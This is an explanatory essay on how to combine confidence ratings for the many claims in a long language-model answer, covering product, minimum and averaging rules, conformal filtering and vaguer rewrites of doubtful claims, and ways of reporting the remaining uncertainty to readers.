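Multiplying accurate ratings gives the probability of success only if the requirements are independent, each one is necessary, and together they are sufficient. King and colleagues asked three models to judge whether the splits met the logical conditions, using 50 splits from each model on each set of test tasks. In Qwen's splits of EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks, the judges found that only 42% to 64% of the smaller claims were necessary for the larger claim they came from, depending on the judge. For GPT-5.6 Sol's splits, the range was 65% to 80%. Qwen also had to restate general claims in terms of the particular task, and only 14% to 48% of its restatements kept the original meaning.

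An unnecessary requirement makes the product too low. Suppose a task has five real requirements, each with a rating of 0.95, and the model adds an optional one with a rating of 0.60. The product falls from 0.77 to 0.46, although the chance of success hasn't changed. A missing requirement makes the product too high, because the product leaves out one way the task could fail.

A single mistaken rating can distort the overall confidence as much as a bad split. In one successful run, the agent tried to open a support case with a status that the system doesn't allow. The system rejected it, and the agent corrected the status and finished the task. But the evidence gathered for the rating left out the correction, so the requirement to follow company policy was rated 0.10. Two other requirements were rated 0.95 and 0.93, yet the confidence in the whole task fell to 0.08. The minimum would have been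 no higher than 0.10. The mean of those three ratings is 0.66, because averaging dilutes a mistaken rating just as it dilutes a real failure.

### Two errors that may cancel out

On the main EnterpriseOps-Gym test, 39% of the runs succeeded, and the product of Qwen's ratings also averaged 0.39. When GPT-5.6 Sol made the splits and the ratings for the same runs, the average product was only 0.15, and the calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.24. Both products assume that the requirements are independent, so that assumption can't by itself explain why Qwen's average was about right and Sol's was far too low. Qwen's match with the success rate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for accurate ratings and independent requirements.

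A plausible explanation is that two errors cancel out for Qwen. Positive dependence makes a product too low, and overconfident ratings make it too high. This is an inference, because King and colleagues checked only whether whole tasks succeeded, not whether each requirement was met.

Suppose each task has ten requirements and Qwen rates each one 0.91, so the product of the ratings is 0.39. Suppose also that agents meet each requirement 85% of the time. If the requirements were independent, only 20% of runs would succeed, but if failures cluster in the hardest tasks, 39% could succeed. The product would then match the success rate, even though every rating was too high and the requirements were not independent. If GPT-5.6 Sol rated each requirement 0.83, its ratings would be closer to the actual 85%, but their product would be 0.16, well below the 39% success rate.

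The requirements in Qwen's splits rarely repeat one another. For EnterpriseOps-Gym, the judges found that 96% to 97% of the pairs they examined neither implied nor contradicted each other. Literal overlap is therefore unlikely to be the main source of dependence, but a confusing task could still cause an agent to fail several distinct requirements. Checking each requirement separately could test the explanation by showing how overconfident the ratings are and how often failures occur together. If the two errors do cancel out, a better rater could make the product of the ratings less accurate, and the method would need recalibrating whenever the rater changed.

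### Training a model on final answers alone

An experiment on mathematics shows this kind of cancellation more directly, because it checked both whole answers and individual steps. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a solution in steps and gave a confidence for each. The only feedback during training was whether the final answer was right.

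In one version, they multiplied the step confidences to get a confidence p for the whole answer, and in another they took the minimum. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

y − (p − y)².

The model therefore gained by solving the problem and by giving an accurate p. In a third version, it gave one confidence for the whole answer. The test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. GPT-5 had the correct final answers and judged whether each step was right.

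| Version | Calibration error, whole answers | AUROC, whole answers | Calibration error, steps | AUROC, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.456 | 0.617 |
| Trained with the product | 0.166 | 0.883 | 0.311 | 0.741 |
| Trained with the minimum | 0.220 | 0.863 | 0.258 | 0.788 |
| Trained with one overall confidence | 0.177 | 0.902 | – | – |

The product gave better calibration for whole answers, and the minimum did for steps. The calibration error here is a smoothed version of the usual one, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for agents.

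This happens because a product can be low even when every step confidence is high. If the model writes a wrong solution with ten steps and gives each step 0.8, the product is 0.11. The penalty (p − y)² is then only about 0.01, so training does little to lower the confidence in any step. With the minimum, p is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.64. To bring p down to 0.11, the model has to give at least one step a confidence of 0.11. Lowering one step from 0.80 to 0.79 reduces the penalty by 0.016 with the minimum, but by only 0.0003 with the product.

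Wu and colleagues found that the confidences in different steps of a solution were highly correlated, and that wrong solutions often contained several errors. Training with the product compensates for this dependence by making the confidence in each step too high. In an extreme case, the ten steps of a solution are either all right or all wrong, and half of the solutions are right. The correct confidence for each step is then 0.5, but the product of the ten confidences is about 0.001. For the product to be 0.5, the confidence in each step has to be about 0.933.

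The minimum doesn't fully solve the problem. Its calibration error for steps was still 0.258, and about 46% of the steps were wrong. Only the least certain step affects the minimum, so a solution with three wrong steps can get the right whole-answer confidence while two of those steps keep high scores. The effect of the rule is also harder to isolate here than in the comparison for agents, where every rule used the same ratings, because each rule shaped a different model and the two models wrote different solutions.

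Feedback on every statement avoids the problem. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. In the version described here, a copy of the model checked the sentences against source pages during training, and the model earned a higher reward when its confidence matched the result. After this training, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters rated the sentences of fixed biographies with a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.241 for the original model. The confidence averaged over each passage also improved. But this training needs evidence about every sentence, whereas the method used by Wu and colleagues needed only an answer key.

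### Predicting the share of true claims

Bouchard and colleagues compared the rules on a target that suits the average, the share of an answer's claims that were correct. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 4 Maverick) each wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For every question, each model wrote one main answer and ten more for comparison. A program split the main answer into claims and scored each one, for example by how strongly the other answers implied it. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the claims against Wikipedia.

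They measured how closely confidence tracked these grades using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points fall on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. On biographies, taking the mean of the implication-based claim scores gave correlations of 0.56 to 0.73, depending on the model. Across the different ways of scoring claims, the simple mean did best overall. The geometric mean and a rank-weighted mean came close, and did better in about a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. Using the minimum lowered the correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

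The minimum is a poor guide to the share of true claims because a single doubtful claim hardly changes the expected share. It also depends on one claim score, so an error in that score can change the result a lot, while averaging reduces the effect of such errors.

The experiment doesn't show that the average is best for every purpose. The grade was itself an average, and Bouchard and colleagues did not include the product in the comparison. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration. For example, if three answers are 50%, 60% and 70% true, confidences of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 have a correlation of 1 with the truth but are all too high. Most of the claim scores in the study were at best moderately calibrated.

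The test would have been very different if the same biographies had been graded by whether every claim was true. The answers had about 25 claims on average, and the most accurate model on biographies got 79% of its claims right. If errors were independent, fewer than 0.3% of its biographies would be free of them. That figure would be higher if errors clustered in some biographies, but the correct confidence would probably still be low for most of them, and an average claim confidence near 0.8 would be far too high. The best rule depends on the target, so readers need to know which target a study used to interpret the winner it reports.

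### Combining many judgements or asking for one

A user could instead skip the rules and ask the model for one confidence in the whole answer. King and colleagues tested this on 495 development runs. When they asked Qwen for one number and suggested that it think in terms of requirements, the calibration error was 0.38. When they gave it the requirements already split out, with the evidence attached, the error was 0.35. Rating each requirement separately and multiplying the ratings reduced it to 0.10. The split alone made little difference, so most of the improvement came from rating the requirements separately and multiplying.

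The single judgement still had some use. Its AUROC was 0.73 without the finished split and 0.61 with it, compared with 0.68 for the product. Its main fault was overconfidence. In the main tests, it gave most runs a confidence above 0.9, even on tasks where fewer than half of the runs succeeded.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if there are labelled examples. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen to fit those examples. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. King and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their product and to the single confidence obtained by a plain request. They used two further sets of tasks, SWE-Bench Verified, which contains real software problems, and SkillsBench, which contains long tasks with supplied instructions.

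| Tasks | One confidence | One confidence, rescaled | Product | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| SkillsBench | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The numbers are calibration errors. The product stays ahead in every row, but rescaling removes most of its original lead on EnterpriseOps-Gym and SkillsBench. Rescaling makes the product's calibration worse on SWE-Bench Verified, probably because the constant came from development tasks with a different mix of successes and failures. Much of the product's advantage in the original scores therefore comes from comparing it with a model that nobody had corrected for overconfidence. The mathematics results support this, since a model that had learned to give one overall confidence was about as well calibrated as one that had learned to multiply.

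It also matters whether the correction comes before or after the claims' confidence ratings are combined. Abbasli and colleagues rescale each claim's rating first, which doesn't correct for dependence between claims. Rescaling the combined rating can correct for both overconfidence and dependence, but it leaves the individual ratings unchanged.

The share of true claims in an answer can be estimated by averaging a model's confidence in each claim or by asking once about the whole answer. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, which found that models were generally better calibrated on whole answers than on single claims, also compared these two approaches, using three small models and three sets of questions. In one method, confidence was the probability that the model gave to the word "True" when asked whether the text was true. With this method, averaging over claims gave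 a lower calibration error than asking about the whole answer for every model on every question set. For a Llama 3 model's biographies, the error was 0.272 with averaging and 0.451 without it.

When the models gave numerical ratings instead, averaging was better calibrated in seven of the nine cases. The exceptions were biographies by a Mistral model, where calibration error rose from 0.371 to 0.414, and by a Qwen2 model, where it rose from 0.243 to 0.407. In both cases, the averaged ratings still ranked the answers better by factual accuracy.

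The Mistral results also show when averaging makes a model look better calibrated than it is. When the model judged each claim with the surrounding text in view, its calibration error was 0.248 for claims but only 0.083 for whole answers. With numerical ratings, the errors were almost the same, at 0.445 for claims and 0.414 for whole answers. If a model overrates nearly all its claims by 0.4, the errors can't offset one another, and the average is about 0.4 too high. A large error for whole answers therefore usually means that the model's confidence in its claims is off in the same direction for most of them.

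Bouchard and colleagues compared averaged claim scores with methods that measure how similar whole answers are. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the implication scores had a correlation of 0.73 with factual accuracy, compared with 0.59 for the best whole-answer method. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.56 and 0.55. On the science and geography questions, a whole-answer method did better than every claim-based method for GPT-4o-mini. Splitting an answer into claims lets the reader find the doubtful parts, but it doesn't guarantee a better overall score.

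### Choosing among several solutions

Researchers face the same choice of rules with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. These models are commonly used for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to one problem and a program picks the one with the highest combined score. Only the ranking of the solutions matters here, so the scores don't have to be calibrated.

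The right rule depends on what a step's score means. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes the probability that a step is correct from the probability that the solution will reach the right answer from that point. Researchers can estimate the second probability by Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model finishes the solution many times and they count how often it succeeds. Suppose these estimates are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95 after three steps. The product is 0.33 and the minimum is 0.50, but the solution now has a 95% chance of being right. Each estimate already reflects the steps before it, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly.

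The experimental results matched this reasoning. For models trained on Monte Carlo estimates, the score of the last step worked much better than the product or the minimum. For models trained on judgements of each step by people or another language model, the product and the minimum worked better than the last score.

Wu and colleagues found a similar limit with a critic, a separate network that learns during training to predict whether the final answer will be right. Its last score was the best calibrated of their confidences in whole answers, with a calibration error of 0.061. But its earlier scores couldn't locate mistakes, because they fell when the solution reached a contradiction rather than at the faulty step that caused it.

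The differences between reasonable rules are usually small. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last score with the product for choosing among eight solutions. Average accuracy was 40.7% against 40.6% for solutions by a small Qwen model, 24.7% against 23.7% for a small Llama model, and 42.1% with either rule for a larger one. It also cites an earlier finding by Hunter Lightman and colleagues that the product and the minimum differ little. One would expect this if most bad solutions contain a step with a very low score, since that step lowers both the product and the minimum.

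The rules can still rank solutions differently when their lengths differ. A solution with five steps at 0.90 each has a product of 0.59, and one with ten steps at 0.92 each has a product of 0.43. The geometric means are 0.90 and 0.92, so the order reverses. The product is unfairly low for the longer solution if it merely divides the same work into smaller steps, but if it has more places to go wrong, the geometric mean does not reflect the extra risk. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tested five rules on problems that combine images and text, and the geometric mean was the best or close to the best throughout.

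Researchers don't always choose the rule that scores highest. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, while the maximum did poorly because one good step can't make up for errors elsewhere. It still used the minimum, on the grounds that a single error invalidates a proof. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier work in using the product for models that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for models that give other kinds of score. Comparisons between process reward models can therefore mix differences in the models with differences in the rules.

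## Changing the answer so that the whole can be trusted

A system can make an answer more reliable by removing doubtful claims or replacing them with vaguer ones that they imply. But this can lose a lot of information. If an answer has 20 independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, and an editor wants at least a 0.9 probability that every remaining claim is true, the editor can keep only two.

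### Deleting claims below a cut-off

A fixed cut-off, such as the 0.85 in CVS Health's tutorial, doesn't by itself tell anyone how often the surviving claims are all true. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose the cut-off so that this happens at a chosen rate. Their method, conformal factuality, is an application of conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to control an error rate and doesn't need the model's scores to be probabilities. It works as follows:

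1. Collect n questions like the ones users will ask, and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims, score every claim for reliability, and have people label it true or false.
3. For each answer, write down the highest score that a false claim received, or 0 if there are no false claims. Deleting everything at or below that score leaves only true claims.
4. Sort these n values from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate. This is the cut-off.
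5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the cut-off, and have a model merge them into readable text.

Suppose one labelled answer has true claims at 0.93, 0.84 and 0.66 and false ones at 0.70 and 0.35. Its value is 0.70, and the true claim at 0.66 would be lost along with the false ones. Together with eight other answers, the sorted values are

0, 0.35, 0.42, 0.51, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78, 0.91.

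For an error rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth value, 0.78. For 10%, it is the ninth value, 0.91. A new answer with claims at 0.97, 0.92, 0.85, 0.74 and 0.60 would keep three claims at the first cut-off and two at the second. For 5%, the position rounds up to 10, but there are only nine values, so the system would have to delete every claim. A 5% error rate requires at least 19 labelled answers.

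The method works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of the highest-scoring false claim in its answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has an 8/10 chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the cut-off of 0.78 removes every false claim. The claims within an answer need not be independent, because the ranking uses only one score from each answer.

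Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets, labelling the claims themselves. A claim's score was the number of times it appeared in five fresh answers. For biographies, deleting roughly half the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. For maths problems, deleting about a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

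### A rate over many answers

The guarantee is that, over many repetitions of the whole procedure, at least 80% of filtered answers contain no false claim. This doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is free of false claims. If a program labeled every filtered answer 0.8, the labels would be calibrated but useless for telling good answers from bad.

The rate can also hide large differences between topics. If 90% of the questions are on familiar topics, the system could answer 87% of those without errors and only 17% of the rest, and still reach 80% overall.

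The share of future answers that are free of errors also depends on which labelled examples happen to be chosen. The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a user normally has just one. With nine examples, there is about a 7% chance that the cut-off will be so low that the share falls below 60%. The standard deviation of that share across calibration sets is 0.12 with nine examples and 0.04 with 99.

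One way to handle the differences between topics is to calibrate each group of questions separately. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for categories such as types of medical question. Every group then has its own guarantee, though a small group gets a stricter cut-off and loses more claims.

Noh and colleagues also use the product rule to filter claims. Their program sorts the claims from most to least certain and keeps adding them as long as the product of their scores stays above a cut-off. It again uses labelled answers to set the cut-off. With a product cut-off of 0.8, an answer with 20 claims at 0.98 keeps 11 of them. An ordinary cut-off of 0.9 on single claims would keep all 20, whose joint probability is only 0.67 if they are independent. The product therefore reflects the answer's length, unlike a cut-off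 on single claims. Noh and colleagues report that their method keeps substantially more true claims than earlier methods at the same error rate. Part of that gain may come from better scores, which combine the judgements of several models.

### When later steps need earlier ones

Deleting claims one by one works for a biography, where most claims stand alone, but in a derivation it can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about points on a straight line. The model calculated the slope as −3/2, wrote it again as −9/(p − 2), set the two equal and correctly found that p = 8. It then made a mistake in calculating another unknown, q. The ordinary filter deleted the mistake but also the second expression for the slope, so the remaining text set two expressions equal but showed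 only one of them.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore ask for coherent factuality, which requires each claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. They use GPT-4o to map which claims depend on which. Their program deletes the claims that score below a cut-off, then every claim that depends on a deleted one. If the cut-off is 0.7 and the second expression for the slope scores 0.6, the program also deletes the claim that p = 8, which depends on that expression, even if it scores 0.9.

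The calibration has to use these pruned solutions. Choosing the cut-off for separate claims and pruning afterwards deletes more than necessary, because the cut-off is chosen without counting the further errors that pruning removes.

On competition maths problems, about 90% of the filtered solutions met the stricter standard while keeping close to 80% of their claims. Coherent fragments also helped GPT more than ordinary ones when the researchers asked it to fill the gaps. GPT's error rate on the problems was 28%. With solutions filtered for a 5% error rate, it fell to 10% for coherent fragments but only to 26% for ordinary ones. With solutions filtered for a 10% error rate, the figures were about 11% and 17%.

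GPT-4o struggled to map solutions with many claims. For biographies, it produced nonsensical maps in which claims depended on each other in circles, as one might expect, since a biography is close to a list. Another difficulty is that an ordinary map of dependencies can't express that any one of several claims would be enough to support another. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge this, as does *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which applies the same idea to scientific text. If the map links the volcano's date to the ship's log, deleting the log also deletes the date, even though the ice core and the tax petition still support it.

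### Making claims vaguer

Making a claim vaguer is often better than deleting it. In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, dropping the month from the opening date raises the credence from 0.90 to 0.95, which halves the doubt and keeps the year. If each of the 20 claims at 0.95 has a vaguer version at 0.995, the answer can keep all 20 in vaguer form with a joint probability of 0.905, assuming independence. Reaching a similar joint probability by deletion alone would leave only two claims.

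Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, use a model's alternative answers to find the vaguer version. They ask the model a question 100 times and group the replies by meaning. Starting from the most common reply, they add similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the 100, then have GPT-4o write a claim that fits everything in the set and nothing outside it. If the replies to a question about the largest city in the United States are split between Los Angeles and New York, the claim might be "a coastal city". They use questions with known answers to work out how large the share must be to reach a target accuracy.

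When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kyiv, which was wrong. Its vaguer answer, a major cultural and historical centre of Ukraine, was right. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, giving vaguer answers made a small Llama 3 model more accurate than GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% right. The grading accepted any relevant answer that was consistent with the correct one, so the small model could score higher than GPT-4o by being less specific, without knowing more.

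Jiang and colleagues measured what was lost by estimating how surprising each claim would be to someone who had seen only the question. The estimated surprise fell steadily as the claims became vaguer. They also trained the small model to rewrite claims in a single step, since asking every question 100 times takes a lot of computation. The trained versions raised the share of claims in biographies that Wikipedia supported, and raised it further when the researchers asked for more certainty. The untrained model didn't reliably follow that request.

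*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces selective abstraction, a method for making doubtful claims in long answers less specific. The model splits its answer into claims and gives a confidence score for each. For every claim that scores below a cut-off, it writes progressively vaguer versions and scores those too. A program picks the most specific version above the cut-off, and the model rewrites the answer using the chosen versions. For Amelia Earhart's date of birth, the scores might be 0.60 for 24 July 1897, 0.75 for July 1897 and 0.92 for 1897. With a cut-off of 0.85, the answer would give only the year.

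To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of information. They estimate how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

I = 1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of all people)

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. On a measure that gives rarer facts higher values, "born in London" has an information value of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing the first with the second therefore keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none. The measure doesn't account for what the reader wanted to know, so the lost 30% may be what they were asking about.

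They then averaged the share of false claims over all the levels of retained information that both methods reached. Across five models, making claims vaguer instead of deleting them lowered this average by a relative 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on questions about a wider range of subjects. The largest reduction was on GPT-5.2's biographies, from 11.6% to 7.5%. Much of the benefit comes from rewriting doubtful claims at all, since a version that rewrote each one freely, without a ranked series, was only 7% to 8% worse on average and was marginally better on one model's biographies.

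Making claims vaguer doesn't help when the model is sure of a false claim, such as a misconception it has memorised, because the program leaves confident claims in full detail.

### No false claims, or only a few

Conformal factuality counts an answer as a failure if even one false claim survives. In multiple testing, where statisticians run many tests at once and each might give a false positive, the matching measure is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive. The false discovery rate, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995, is the expected share of false positives among all the positives. For a filtered answer, the family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one surviving claim is false, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of surviving claims that are false. These correspond to the joint probability and the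 average rule, respectively.

Suppose a model has calibrated credences of 0.99 in each of ten claims, 0.95 in each of five, 0.80 in each of three and 0.50 in each of two. A program keeps as many claims as it can, starting with the most certain.

| Limit | Claims kept if it applies to the chance of any false claim | Claims kept if it applies to the expected share of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
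| 5% | 5 | 17 |

The family-wise error rate is the chance that the answer contains any error. The doubts of the ten best claims add up to 0.1, so an answer with only those claims has a rate of at most 10%, however the claims depend on one another. Adding an eleventh claim would raise the rate to 14% if the claims are independent. The false discovery rate is the expected share of claims that are wrong. The doubts of all 20 claims add up to 1.95, so this rate is 1.95/20, or 9.75%, and every claim can stay.

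The second standard keeps two to three times as much here, but that includes two claims that are no more likely to be true than false. The ten near-certain claims raise the average enough to keep those two in, just as safe background facts raised the average for an answer with a doubtful drug dose.

Controlling the false discovery rate is technically harder because standard methods assume that a stricter cut-off never raises the rate, but it can. Suppose an answer has three true claims, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70, and one false claim, with a score of 0.90. A cut-off of 0.6 keeps all four claims, and a quarter of them are false. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 removes two true claims, so half of the remaining claims are false.

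Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, get round this by starting with the strictest cut-off and loosening it until the average share of false claims in the labelled answers reaches the limit. As a precaution, they include in that average one imaginary answer that is entirely false, so with 99 labelled answers and a limit of 10%, false claims in the real answers can average at most 9.1%. The guaranteed bound is slightly above the limit, by an amount that depends on how much the cut-off would move if one example changed.

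They tested this on medical answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of false claims stayed at or below every limit they tried. The filter kept at least as many true claims as two other methods of controlling that share, and often many more. They didn't measure how much more it kept than a filter that allows no false claims.

The closest measured comparison is less encouraging than the table. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried requiring only a chosen fraction of the surviving claims to be true, again in a chosen share of answers, but the gains were small. This may be partly because the answers were short. If eight claims survive and 90% must be true, all eight must be true, because seven out of eight is only 87.5%.

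Other recent methods also aim to limit the share of errors. Jiang and colleagues control the error rate of single claims. By linearity, this would also limit the expected share of errors in a long answer if its claims resembled the calibration questions. Goren and colleagues choose their confidence cut-off to meet a target share of false claims. When they calibrated on 30% of the questions, the share on the rest was usually close to the target, with some variation between runs. *IntroConformal* (2026) applies a similar limit to models that answer questions about images, and guarantees that, in expectation, at least 83% of surviving claims are true. It counts an answer with no surviving claims as free of errors.

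### Empty answers, unfamiliar questions and poor scores

Counting empty answers as correct is common, and it can make a filter look better than it is. If 30 of 100 filtered answers are empty, 60 contain only true claims and 10 contain an error, the filter meets a 90% target, but only 60 of the 70 non-empty answers (86%) are correct.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the filters on biographies, maths problems and search questions, with reference text available to the model. At strict levels, the filters kept few of the true claims and often left the answer empty. Chen and colleagues propose reporting how many answers are empty, how many of the others are fully correct, and how often the filtered text still contains enough to answer the question.

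In another test, a cut-off set using labelled answers from GPT-4 was applied to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, with the largest drop in maths. Some scoring methods stayed above the target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they didn't consistently meet the target with other models. An organisation that changes its model would therefore need to label new examples.

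In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Reliability fell sharply as the share of replaced claims rose. It returned to the target when they also added enough false claims to the calibration answers, but far more of the filtered answers were then empty. The scores couldn't separate the planted claims from the true ones, so the only safe cut-off removed nearly everything.

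The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, because false claims would then often score highly in the labelled answers and push the cut-off up. Better scores leave more of the answer in place. Chen and colleagues found that larger models weren't reliably better at scoring, and that a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion. Small models trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat general language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation. This result may not hold for questions without a reference text to check against.

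Merging the surviving claims into fluent text can also reintroduce errors. The guarantee assumes that merging adds and removes nothing, but a language model may invent a link between two claims that no longer belong together. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) raises this problem and proposes changing how the model samples its answers, rather than editing finished ones. The sampling favours complete answers that already fall within a high-confidence range.

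## What an honest report of confidence should say

Filtering makes a long answer more reliable but rarely removes all doubt, so the reader still needs to know how much is left. For an answer with 20 claims, each with 0.95 confidence, a system could state the claims flatly, add a general warning, mark every claim, or give one number for the whole answer. Readers can draw a false conclusion from any of these, even when the report is accurate.

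### What a speaker owes the listener

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in the 1990s that people should assert a claim only if they know it. This knowledge norm explains why "it's raining, but I don't know whether it is" sounds absurd, and why "how do you know?" is a fair reply to a flat statement. It also explains a common reaction to lotteries. If someone says "your ticket lost" based only on the odds, the ticket's owner can reasonably complain even if the ticket did lose.

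Matthew Weiner holds that a flat statement only has to be true, so an experienced naval captain may predict an attack at nightfall without knowing that it will come. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey hold that the statement has to be reasonable to believe. Lackey's example is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She doesn't believe what she tells her pupils, so she can't know it, yet she seems to do nothing wrong. Jason Stanley sets a stricter standard than knowledge and requires certainty.

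Suppose 19 of the 20 claims are true. If a credence of 0.95 makes a claim reasonable to believe, all 20 pass the norm that Douven and Lackey favour. The false claim fails Weiner's truth norm, and all 20 fail Stanley's certainty norm. The false claim also fails the knowledge norm, and whether the other 19 pass it depends on the evidence behind the credence, as in the blue bus case. A claim supported only by a statistic is like the remark about the lottery ticket, and an honest speaker would put "probably" in front of it.

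Reasonable belief seems the most workable standard for long answers, because nobody who makes 20 claims with 95% confidence in each can count on all of them being true. But the standard applies to one claim at a time. It permits a speaker to state all 20 without hedging, even though there is a 64% chance that at least one is wrong if the claims are independent. The speaker still has to tell the listener about that risk.

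### A warning under every answer

A writer can follow twenty unqualified claims with "some of this may be wrong" and sound normal, as in the preface paradox, whereas "The bridge opened in March 1932, but that may be wrong" sounds like taking the claim back. The general warning is honest, but it gives readers almost no information because it is true of nearly every long answer.

ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Claude and Gemini have had similar ones. Such a notice may help a newcomer who thinks chatbots are never wrong, but it can't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one.

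The model that knows 90% of topics well gives 20-claim answers that are free of errors 74% of the time. If the same notice appears under every answer, the reader's estimate stays at 74% for all of them. A notice that appears under only some answers can still be useful when the detector behind it makes many mistakes. For example, if the notice appears under 80% of the answers on unfamiliar topics and 10% of those on familiar ones, an answer with the notice has a 43% chance of being free of errors, and an answer without it has an 80% chance.

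A general warning can also mislead. "Some of this may be wrong" is true of the answer with the doubtful drug dose, but it implies that every claim is slightly doubtful, when the dose accounts for 72% of the expected errors. If the system can tell which claim is doubtful, a general warning leaves out what the reader most needs to know.

### The same 20 claims in six formats

Readers can still make a particular mistake with a more specific report. The figures in this table are for 20 claims, each with a confidence of 0.95, and the first figure assumes the claims are independent.

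| Format | What the reader sees | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that every claim is true | "36%" | Most of the answer is wrong |
| Expected share true | "95%" | There is a 95% chance of no errors |
| A mark on each claim | "95%", 20 times | The whole answer is 95% certain too |
| Expected number of errors | "About one error" | There is exactly one error |
| Named weak points | "Check the year she moved to Vienna" | Everything else is safe |
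| Shared assumption | "All of this assumes we have the right Anna Novak" | If she is the right one, every claim is true |

A bare percentage is ambiguous, because 36% and 95% can both be correct for the same answer. Stating what each percentage refers to removes the ambiguity, as in "about 95% of these claims should be true, but there is only a 36% chance that all of them are".

The expected number of errors is easier to grasp and doesn't depend on how errors cluster, but clustering affects what the reader should do after finding one. Suppose someone checks one of 20 claims and it is false. If every answer contains exactly one error, the other 19 claims are fine. If errors are independent, the reader should expect 0.95 more, almost as many as before. If errors cluster on unfamiliar topics, the reader should expect more than six others, because the false claim is a sign that the topic is one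 of these. Telling readers to expect "about one error" encourages them to stop looking after the first, which is right only if every answer contains exactly one.

Naming the weakest claims works well when one or two claims account for most of the doubt, but it helps little when an answer makes 20 claims that are all equally doubtful.

The last format is less common and deserves more use. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims about a chemist called Anna Novak, and there is a 4% chance that the model has confused her with someone of the same name. If it has the right person, each claim has a 0.99 chance of being true, and if it has the wrong one, they are all false. The credence in each claim is 0.96 × 0.99, or about 0.95 again. Marking each claim separately would show 20 small doubts, but not that most of the doubt comes from one assumption. If the report names that assumption, the reader knows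 to check her identity first. If the check confirms that the model has the right person, the expected number of errors falls from about 1 to 0.2. The system also has to give the 0.99, or a reader who has confirmed her identity may think that nothing else can be wrong.

### What readers do with confidence reports

There is good evidence that people would read 0.95 confidence in each claim as close to 0.95 confidence in the whole answer. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people a choice of bets. One, with a 50% chance of winning, was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. Most people preferred a bet with a 48% chance, which was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. They also preferred the 50% bet to one with a 52% chance, which was on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was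 10% red.

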